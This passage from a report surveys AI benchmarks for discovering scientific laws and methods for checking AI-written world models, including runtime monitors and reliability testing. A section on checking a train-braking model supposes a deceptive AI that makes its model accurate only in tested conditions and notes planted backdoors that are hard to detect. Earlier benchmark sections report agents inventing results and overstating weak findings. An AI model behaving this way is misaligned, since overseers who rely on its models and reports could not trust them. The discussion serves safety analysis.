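Automated model discovery usually runs as a loop. A language model proposes an equation or a short program with unknown numbers, and standard software fits those numbers to the data. The language model then examines where the fitted version fails and proposes a better one. If it can run experiments, it also chooses the next measurement.

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten small worlds of this kind from published scientific models. In one, the agent can ask for the length of a dugong, a large sea mammal, at any age, and has to discover how dugongs grow. Suppose the hidden law, in metres, is

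length = 2.6 − 0.87^age

At ages 1 and 5 the lengths are 1.73 and 2.10 metres. A straight line fits both perfectly, but a curve that levels off fits them too. Measuring at age 3 would hardly help to choose between them, because the line predicts 1.92 metres and the true curve 1.94. At age 30 the line predicts 4.4 metres and the curve 2.6, so one measurement there rules out the line. But the agent must have thought of the curve, or at least doubted the line, to see why age 30 is worth measuring.

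Gandhi and colleagues grade each experiment by its expected information gain:

EIG(d) = average over outcomes y of [H(θ) − H(θ | y, d)]

Here d is the experiment, θ stands for the unknown numbers in the true model, and H is the uncertainty about them. If eight values of θ are equally likely, an experiment that splits them four and four gains 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single value from the other seven gains 0.54 bits on average. The agent must also explain its findings, within a length limit, to a second AI that has seen no data. The accuracy of the second AI's predictions then measures the quality of the explanation.

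The 2025 study tested systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all of them struggled with both the experiments and the models, though larger systems did better than smaller ones. Letting an agent write and fit its own statistical programs did not reliably help. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) leaves out two of the ten worlds because a language model plays the human participants in them, which makes them doubtful tests of science.

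*LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes well-known "AI scientist" systems, including Google's AI co-scientist, as sharing a generate-and-fit pattern. A more basic weakness of this loop is that when it stops improving, the system does not test whether its proposals are poor or the data cannot contain the answer. For example, trying more equations would not help a system find an infectious period from early case counts alone.

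### Laws that no textbook contains

A language model may recall a physical law instead of discovering it, because its training data covers most of textbook physics. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) guards against this with 239 problems of two kinds. Some rearrange a familiar equation to solve for a different variable, much as the pendulum formula T₀ = 2π√(L/g) can become g = 4π²L/T₀². Others include invented terms. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives.

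Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) point out in *NewtonBench* that an AI system can still recall a known equation after it has been rewritten, so they changed the laws themselves. In real physics, doubling the distance between two bodies divides the gravitational force by 4. If the force falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, doubling the distance divides it by about 2.8, and an agent that relies on memory gets the wrong answer.

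The researchers made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones. They set three tasks for each altered law, presenting it alone, in a simple system and in a complex system, for a total of 324 tasks. In the two harder settings, the agent sees only the output of the whole system and must infer the hidden law using other equations that the researchers supply. An answer counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of its constants.

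Yu, Feng and colleagues reran the benchmark in November 2026 (*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, 2026). The systems they tested included Muse-Glimmer-30B, which has 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and is small by current standards.

| AI system | Easy laws, alone | Hard laws, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025 study) | 16.7% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
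| GPT-5-mini (2025 study) | 89.6% | 4.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025 study) | 90.3% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (2026 study) | 94.4% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass (2026 study) | 94.4% | 16.7% | 72.1% |

EpiCompass is a program by Yu and colleagues that organises an AI's investigation. It keeps a tree of hypotheses and records which experiments support or contradict each one. The AI considers four candidates whenever it proposes a hypothesis, and has to review the whole tree before it submits an answer.

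Yu and colleagues designed EpiCompass after studying how a cheaper Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, went wrong. In 25.1 per cent of its attempts at NewtonBench, the model made claims that its own data did not support, sometimes because it had invented results. In 15.7 per cent, it identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. EpiCompass cut these rates to 19.8 and 9.5 per cent. The share of attempts that explored too few ideas fell less, from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent.

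NewtonBench leaves out some of the hardest parts of modelling. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables are already known in each task, so an agent cannot fail by overlooking one. The standard measurements are also free of noise. When Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of only 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12 to 16 per cent. Its numerical predictions stayed fairly accurate as the noise grew, so it was submitting formulas that had the wrong form but still fitted the data well. Such formulas may fail badly outside the range of the experiments.

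### Formulas from current research

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used real scientific problems instead of altered textbook laws. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines. To measure recall, they gave fourteen AI systems only the names of a problem's variables and asked for the best published formula. All fourteen systems could reproduce the formula for 11 of the problems, and none of them could for another 46.

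In the first half of the benchmark, the AI gets existing data and tries to find a better formula than scientists have published. A score of 50 means its formula is as accurate on new data as the best published one, and 100 is perfect. GPT-6 came first with an average of 51.3, so its formulas were about as accurate as the best published ones overall.

In the second half, the researchers add new terms to a published formula and build a simulator that follows the modified formula. The AI has to find the new law by choosing experiments. It scores 50 for finding only the published part and 100 for the complete structure. GPT-6 averaged 72.5, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 58.7, and most of the others were near 50, about what a system would score if it found the published formula every time but never found anything new.

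Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula respected the scientific constraints on its problem. In one nuclear physics task, an AI's most accurate formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When two systems' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid 53.6 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), which is hardly better than chance. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the strongest of the seven agents approached human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored far lower on whether the mechanisms they proposed gave any scientific insight.

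Huang and colleagues also scored the formulas that each AI in SciLaws-Bench considered before submitting its answer. The weaker systems had proposed laws as good as those of the leading systems, but then submitted worse ones. Better tests for choosing among candidates might therefore reduce some of the difference without a more capable AI.

### When nobody says there is a law to find

In all these benchmarks, the AI is told that there is something to discover. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left this out and simply invited AI systems to explore simulated rooms containing balls and boxes. The systems could push, throw and hold objects, and build instruments such as a pendulum. One room had ordinary physics, and each of the other fourteen had one altered law.

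In one room, a force drives a red ball northward, but pushing or throwing any object briefly switches the force off. Both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again unexpectedly. Gemini continued its planned tests, while GPT-6 Astra postponed its own plan, measured the delay, pushed a different ball and found the law.

A discovery counted only if the AI stated the law correctly, including when it applied, and had experiments to support everything it claimed. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other eleven systems never did. The ranking depends heavily on the evidence requirement. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0 per cent, but none of its reports met that requirement. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the reports, which is a reason for some caution about the size of OpenAI's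 lead.

When Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Some of the failures therefore came from not asking the right question, but most remained even with the clue. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40 either way.

The systems also reported laws that didn't exist. In the room with ordinary physics, the grader rejected 36.1 per cent of reports for false discoveries or unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek's model saw a ball roll further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. The ball had been moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

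### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability with small interactive games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The designers made the games new to guard against AI systems solving them from memory. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games draw only on basic knowledge that people share, and the score compares how efficiently the AI and people act.

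When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the paper. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. By October, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), researchers had designed harnesses (software that connects an AI to the game) that performed strongly on the benchmark's public games. This is weaker evidence than success on unseen games, because anyone can study the public games beforehand.

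Confident claims about what AI cannot do have become outdated quickly in this area. In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded from results on a preview of the games that AI systems lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Within months, that was no longer a safe description of the best systems.

The games are still much easier to investigate than most of nature. People designed them so that other people could solve them, and each level has a winning condition that the player can reach, as *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* explains. A scientist studying a new virus has no such condition to confirm that a theory is right, and an experiment may take months. ARC-AGI-3 scores how well the AI plays, so a system can win without writing down the rules, but a verifier needs them in a formal language.

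### Unpublished research and a disputed enzyme

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on something closer to real scientific work: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for each question. It could not look up the findings because the papers were not yet public. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work.

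The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgment about when a problem has been adequately solved. Someone building a world model needs the same kind of judgment, because no program can determine that a model is good enough.

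Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the ratings were not close to acceptance, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software failed in much the same ways.

A seemingly contrary claim came in September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, was also first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

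Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

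Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. That alone does not prove that the agents drew on the group's work, because the results would have had to enter Claude's training data or the material that the agents searched. But benchmark designers try to exclude this same problem of recall, which is much harder to do in a real laboratory.

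Even on Anthropic's account, the discovery is far from a world model. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, and nobody yet knows what the discovered system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not give a picture of the mechanism. The agents did a real part of the science by finding something worth modelling, but no one has written the model yet.

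### Whether more capable systems find better models

General ability clearly matters. On NewtonBench, GPT-5 solved 75.9 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4.1 only 5.8 per cent. On SciLaws-Bench, GPT-6 came first and GPT-4o-mini last for predictive accuracy, scientific validity and recovery of hidden laws. Between these extremes, though, the more capable model does not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less accurate on the real data than the much older GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on NewtonBench than the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although it did much better on chemistry problems.

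Small systems can come close to more capable ones on some of these tasks. With EpiCompass, Muse-Glimmer-30B came within four percentage points of GPT-5's overall NewtonBench score from the year before, although the two studies ran their agents differently. It also found the correct rate law for 85.2 per cent of the enzyme reactions in a chemistry benchmark, compared with 90.1 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also used EpiCompass. It fell behind on harder problems, scoring less than half as much as GPT-5 on NewtonBench's most difficult tasks. On DiscoverPhysics, where the agent has to explain how particles move in a world with unfamiliar physics, it succeeded in 3.0 per cent of single attempts, compared with 15.2 per cent for Gemini.

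The need for a leading system seems to grow as people specify less of the problem in advance. A small system with a good procedure may be enough when the variables are known and experiments are easy to run. Only GPT-6 Astra ever succeeded when the AI also had to notice that something needed explaining, and it usually failed.

The failures may not last. Kirgis and colleagues tested systems near the frontier in mid-2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since. But progress is uneven. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, the SciLaws-Bench score for recovering laws hidden in a simulator rose by 14.2 points, while the score for the scientific validity of laws proposed for real-world data rose by only 1.1, too little for Huang and colleagues to establish that it had improved.

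## Checking a model one did not write

Some AI systems in the previous section proposed good laws and then submitted worse ones, so a better checker might have helped them. As the first section explained, a small program can check a proof that only a very strong AI could have found. If world models worked the same way, the strongest AI could write one, and a weaker system or a team of engineers could decide whether to accept it.

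### Finding a theory and justifying it

In the 1930s, the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper distinguished how scientists find a hypothesis from how they justify it. Popper wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, that how an idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logic of science, which concerns the tests the idea must undergo. On this view, a model from an AI that nobody trusts should undergo the same tests as one from a respected scientist.

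Twentieth-century philosophers contrasted this with an older view, which they attributed to Francis Bacon, that reaching a result by a good method of discovery was part of the evidence for it. Historians now think the contrast was less sharp than those philosophers claimed.

Later critics argued that discovery follows patterns that philosophers can study. Norwood Hanson described reasoning that starts from a surprising fact and looks for the type of hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. Herbert Simon treated discovery as a search, and he and his colleagues wrote a program, BACON, that recovered Kepler's third law from data. Under this law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and has a year of 11.86 Earth years, and both 5.2³ and 11.86² are about 141. But people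 had to tell BACON which data were relevant and what form of law to look for.

These critics accepted that no method of discovery guarantees a correct hypothesis, so someone still has to test the result. Their work also suggests that a less capable checker may struggle to do this, because several hypotheses can usually explain the same facts, and a checker who can't think of the rivals won't know which test would distinguish them. In the dugong example, only someone who suspected that growth levels off would think to measure an old one.

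### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose a salesman wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. There are about 60 quadrillion possible orders, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large road network. But anyone can check a proposed route by confirming that its 20 roads exist and that it visits each town once. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder to solve than to check, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

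*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a similar result for language models by proving that one type of AI grader can recognise correct answers accurately even if it is very unlikely to produce them. The paper tests this with small models trained to verify round trips like the salesman's.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI systems checked their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems step by step. Each system agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. The paper suggests that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the strongest problem-solvers. However, this is a low bar, because if 70 per cent of the steps are correct, a checker that approves every step will agree with the annotators 70 per cent of the time.

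The advantage of checking over producing may also depend on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study in which the language model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, though the paper expresses doubt that the advantage is absent for facts. It also cites cases where AI systems seem better at producing outputs than at checking them.

Even in the travelling salesman problem, an answer is easy to check only if it is a route. If the answer is that no route is short enough, nobody knows of a short proof that would always confirm it. The claim that a world model leaves out nothing important is similar, since it also denies that something exists.

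### What remains after the proof

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a bouncing ball to illustrate the role of a proof. The specification is that the ball never rises above its starting height. This is false in Platzer's first version because the ball may already be moving when the model starts. If it is moving upwards at 5 metres per second, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared, it rises another 1.25 metres. The theorem holds only once the modeller adds assumptions, including that the ball starts at rest.

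A theorem prover can reject the first version without using any facts about balls, just as a program exposed the flaw that let no time pass in the kinematics model. But the prover cannot determine whether someone will throw the ball.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, identifies two questions that remain after a proof: whether the model represents useful real driving, and whether the car's software keeps to the conditions of the verified model. A computer can often help check the software. But the claim that the model is adequate covers situations that nobody has yet observed, so some doubt remains however many predictions prove correct, and a single wrong one can refute the claim.

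### Leaves on the line

Suppose an AI system writes a model in which a train always brakes at 1 metre per second squared. But in autumn, fallen leaves make the rails slippery and halve that rate. A checker who doesn't know about the leaves could check the model in several ways.

The simplest check is to withhold some recordings of real trains from the AI and see whether the model predicts them. If the recordings all come from spring and summer, the model will predict them well even if it is wrong about autumn and winter. A deceptive AI could make the model accurate only in the conditions that the recordings were likely to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly worry that such an AI might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well until it is in use.

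The checker could instead look for conditions that break the model, for example by spraying soapy water on a test track. This check is stronger, but someone has to think of slippery rails or vary the conditions widely enough to include them by chance. The search may also miss a fault planted on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker can make such a fault in an AI system cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know what triggers it. This is a reason to insist on a world model that people can read, rather than a neural network that they can only test.

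An expert audit is the most likely of these methods to reveal the problem, since any experienced railway engineer knows about leaves. But the model contains no false statement about leaves, so the engineer has to ask what could make the braking rate wrong. This is easier than writing the whole model, but it takes some of the same knowledge. If the model is thousands of pages long, she will also need tools to read it. Even if she finds the problem, her employer may ignore her warning, as happened before some of the disasters described earlier.

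A checker can also compare the AI's model with models that scientists already accept, as at level 2 of the framework's scale. This would expose an AI that had ignored a well-known theory of braking. It would not reveal that the AI's model omitted leaves if the published models omitted them too.

Two AI systems that learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistake, so agreement between their models can be weaker evidence than it looks. If each model is wrong in one case in a thousand, both are wrong in only one case in a million if their errors are independent, but more often if they tend to fail on the same cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found such shared errors in computer programs that separate teams had written for the same task. They argued that experiments cannot establish independence when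 the required failure rates are extremely low.

### Monitoring the model during operation

The last method is to keep checking while the train runs. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note in *ModelPlex* that any model differs from the real world, and that a proof applies only if the real system fits the model. They developed a way to derive a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model.

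The monitor takes two successive measurements and tests whether the model allows the system to go from one to the other. If the train is braking fully, its speed is v at one measurement and v⁺ after t seconds, the model requires

v⁺ = v − bt

along with a similar equation for its position. Software derives these conditions from the model in steps that a theorem prover checks. During operation, the monitor only has to insert the measured values.

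Mitsch and Platzer prove that when a check passes, the safety theorem also applies to the real system. If the train was in a state that the theorem covers, and the monitor accepts its next state, then that next state is safe. They also use monitors to check whether the controller's latest choice is safe and will remain safe until the next check. If a check fails, a fallback controller takes over.

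This arrangement can also apply to a machine-learning system. Platzer describes work that lets such a system learn inside a verified "safety sandbox" and steers it back towards safety when its surroundings stop behaving as the model predicts.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that the next check will succeed, and the alarm may come too late. Suppose a train travelling at 40 metres per second starts to brake 800 metres before it has to stop, which is exactly enough distance if it slows at 1 metre per second squared. Because of the leaves, it slows at only 0.5. One second later its speed is 39.5 metres per second instead of 39, so the monitor raises the alarm. The train now needs 1,560 metres to stop but has only 760 left. The fallback controller has no stronger brake to apply, and the train passes the stopping point at about 100 km/h.

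The monitor could not have detected the error sooner, because the braking rate has no effect on the train until it brakes. A driver could test the brakes for one second when the train is still 2,000 metres away. The alarm would then sound with about 1,960 metres left, which is enough to stop. The test would miss the error if the leaves were only on the last stretch.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup system with a more limited specification and its own world model, based on weaker assumptions. For example, the backup might assume that the train brakes at only 0.4 metres per second squared, and so needs 2,000 metres to stop from full speed. The main controller must leave that distance so that the backup can always take over in time, which means the train loses most of the benefit of the main controller's more optimistic model.

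A monitor also needs good sensors and the right variables. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can only partly observe. But if the hospital robot's monitor compared only positions and speeds, it would never raise an alarm about an infection the robot was carrying between wards.

### How many hours without a failure

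A long record of success can support a model even when nobody can list everything that might go wrong, as the 3/N rule for ε showed. To derive that rule, suppose the model fails in any given hour with probability p, independently of other hours. The chance of n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has probability p of failing in any given hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if n hours pass without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours of failure-free testing, which is 342 years for one system or about four months for a thousand copies running at once. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

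Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence is only 63 per cent, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. They add that even this conclusion may stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

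The hours must also be independent. If slippery rails last all day and cause a failure in every hour of that day, 3 million hours amount to 125,000 separate days, and the bound on the share of failing hours rises from one in a million to 24 in a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops methods for cases where one test's result may affect what we should expect from the next.

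Stricter requirements would take too long to test. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

Correcting errors as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs reduced the failure probability per input to about 0.0008. Extrapolating, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

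Testing in simulation is much faster than testing on roads. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on real roads by then, and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles can reveal faults in the driving software, but they cannot show that the world model is adequate, because the simulator is itself a world model.

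The 2020 study develops another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with limited prior evidence and makes pessimistic assumptions about whatever that evidence leaves open. If the checker already has some confidence that the model never fails, the worst case puts the remaining probability on a failure rate just over once in a million hours, since that is the hardest to rule out. The table gives the number of failure-free hours needed to be 95 per cent sure that the model fails less than once in a million hours.

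| Initial confidence that the model never fails | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 75% | 1.8 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly concludes that very strong prior beliefs would need support from other evidence. Engineers may have such confidence in a simple circuit from a manufacturer they know well, but probably not in a model from an AI whose honesty is in doubt. So the model's origin matters here, despite Popper, because a trustworthy author can reduce the testing required.

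Operators can also gather evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method in which operators deploy a system in stages and use its safe operation so far to make a cautious forecast for a limited period ahead. This reduces early risk but suits cars better than systems whose first failure could be catastrophic.

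### Does the framework only move the problem?

As mentioned earlier in connection with DNA synthesis, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem into the world model. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a portfolio of methods. He also maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that searches for inputs that make a program break its rules. But he prefers threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong.

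In the framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues address the more general objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. They reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can make an accurate enough model for some specification, presumably nobody can ensure by any other method that the system meets it.

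The alternatives to a formal model also depend on assumptions. Testers assume that future conditions will resemble the tests, and people who list threats assume that they have thought of the important ones. Writing an assumption down is useful because an engineer can challenge a stated braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, and a monitor can compare it with measurements. But the model does not include the assumption that the rails will be free of leaves. A reader has to work out that the braking rate depends on this, so a missing cause can be almost as hard to notice in a formal model as in a test plan.

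The claim about other methods is less convincing. Researchers can run a randomised trial without a full model of the body, and its evidence, though not a proof, may be enough for a doctor.

The reply therefore shows that other approaches also depend on assumptions, but not that the framework makes those assumptions easier to get right. Threat modelling and world modelling both start with working out what could cause harm, so they need much of the same judgment. The proof adds most where the assumptions are simple but their consequences are hard to work out, as with the braking distance of the European trains. It adds much less for a machine that has to recognise harmful DNA. Hatfield-Dodds jokes that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and nearly all the difficulty is in building the model.

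## What scientists supply and what AI systems can take over

An auditor who knows about leaves on the line already has some of the knowledge she would need to write the train model herself. This suggests that people could choose what the model represents and which simplifications are safe, while an AI system writes these choices in a formal language, fits the numbers and searches for a proof. A system well below the frontier might be able to do this work, because it would not make the decisive choices.

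The freight-train researchers worked roughly this way when they told GPT-5 to ignore rolling resistance because that was the cautious choice. For a larger system, experts would have to put far more of their knowledge into words and judge whether the AI had understood them.

### What experts have not written down

Tacit knowledge is what experts can do or recognise but have not written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

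The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. Collins later explained that the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. At first, scientists could copy a working laser, including its short wire, without knowing that the length mattered. If they then rearranged the parts, the laser might not work, and they wouldn't know why.

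An expert who describes a system to a modeller can also leave out a condition because it has never varied in her experience.

Experts also see problems differently from novices. For *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates, who had taken one course in mechanics, tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as ramps or springs, while the doctoral students grouped them by the physical principle needed to solve them.

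Imagine three such problems. In the first, a block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp 5 metres high. In the second, a ball falls 5 metres. In the third, a block rests on a rough ramp, and the question is how steep the ramp can get before the block slips. A novice might put the two ramps together. An expert would put the first ramp with the ball, because conservation of energy gives the same final speed for both:

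v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 10 × 5) = 10 metres per second

The ramp's angle does not affect this speed, but it determines the answer to the third problem. So an expert who sorts the problems correctly has also worked out which details a model of each can omit.

### Whether AI can learn it anyway

Much of this knowledge may be unwritten only because nobody has needed to write it down. Collins accepted this in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Once physicists understood why the wire had to be short, they could put its length in the instructions. He was more doubtful that people could write down what they learn by living among others, which includes how to ride a bicycle in traffic but not how to balance on one.

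A language model may not need the instructions, because it learns from examples. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) covers practical laboratory problems that virologists usually learn to solve at the bench. Experts averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. This was a written test, so it does not show that o3 would notice such problems in a real laboratory. In 2026, Specula, the agent that writes software models, also recovered programmers' unwritten intentions from the revisions to their code.

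Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. The agents that attempted unpublished AI research did all the engineering but were poor at judging when they had solved a problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) measured how well language models extracted details from papers. The language models scored 79 to 89 per cent on whether a disease model's code was available, but only 53 to 67 per cent on identifying the work's main disciplines.

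Published papers also contain only part of what the AI would have to learn. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) includes a form for recording the assumptions behind a disease model, such as that everyone is equally likely to come into contact with everyone else. One of the options is "Unspecified". When a model's paper doesn't specify an assumption, even an AI that reads it perfectly has to ask the modeller or guess.

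### Three attempts to share the work

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, published in December 2022, divides the work among many AI services and groups of people. AI "modellers" propose descriptions of the world based on data and human ideas. According to Dalrymple, this would reduce people's mental effort to "something more like code review and natural-language feedback". Other services, called elicitors, help people express in the model's language what they want.

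Some modellers search for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. For example, if a model of a hospital allows a ward to use more medicine than the hospital owns, a nurse can spot the error without reading an equation. A version-control system records who has reviewed each part of the model, where people defer to one another and where they disagree.

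DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested a similar division of labour on epidemics. In its ASKE project, researchers helped officials adapt national epidemic models to local conditions and compare the models' predictions of demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators (DARPA, 2021). The successor programme, ASKEM, started in 2022, partly because existing modelling methods fail to record inputs, assumptions and choices, according to DARPA's *ASKEM*. The programme's AI tools extract equations from scientific papers and researchers' notebooks and turn them into models that experts can edit.

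One of these tools is Terarium, a platform from the software company Uncharted that rebuilds models from published equations and records each change and assumption. A managing partner at Uncharted said a key challenge was presenting the results so that researchers could understand them and check their accuracy (quoted in Crouch, 2025, *Terarium Highlighted in Science*).

Science (2025) reported the results of ASKEM's evaluation. Fleetwood, who is hostile to the programme, quotes the article at length in *DARPA Uses AI to Push Viral Pandemic Outbreak Modeling*. The testers built models 83 per cent faster with the tools than with standard methods, and for several problems they produced a practically useful model within a 40-hour week. A job of 240 hours, or six working weeks, would take about 41 hours if "83 per cent faster" means 83 per cent less time, and about 131 hours if it means 1.83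 times the speed. Science's summary, "days instead of weeks", fits the first reading better.

Either saving would be valuable in an epidemic, but faster work does not show that the models were adequate. People had also framed the problems. In one, testers had to estimate how a vaccination campaign would affect the cost of hospital treatment for hepatitis A among a state's homeless drug users. That problem statement already specified the disease, population, intervention and outcome.

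CatColab, from the Topos Institute, focuses on helping people build models together. The institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) describes the goal of guiding a team from unstructured notes to a model precise enough to simulate. The diagrams a team draws have an exact mathematical meaning. In a stock-flow diagram, for example, boxes represent stocks, which are quantities that build up, such as medicine on a shelf, and arrows represent flows, the rates at which stocks rise or fall. Users have been able to join two such diagrams through a shared stock since June 2026, according to the institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026).

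A pharmacist could therefore model a hospital while a wholesaler models its deliveries, and the software could join the two models at the quantity they share, "vials in the pharmacy". But if the pharmacist leaves out vials reserved for particular patients and the wholesaler includes them, the joined model is wrong, so someone has to ask what each of them meant. Topos Institute's *CatColab* recognises a limit of this kind when it aims to combine models "in as close to automatic a way as is consistent with finding truth".

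### Why ARIA stopped funding its own AI

The British agency ARIA has changed its view of which part of this work needs public money. In the first thesis for Safeguarded AI, from February 2024, Dalrymple proposed fine-tuning AI systems at or near human level to help scientists write world models. The AI would extract and clean data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, find models in scientific papers, and propose new ones from data alone. Teams of people would then have to audit the models, because the safety proofs would assume that the models described the world correctly.

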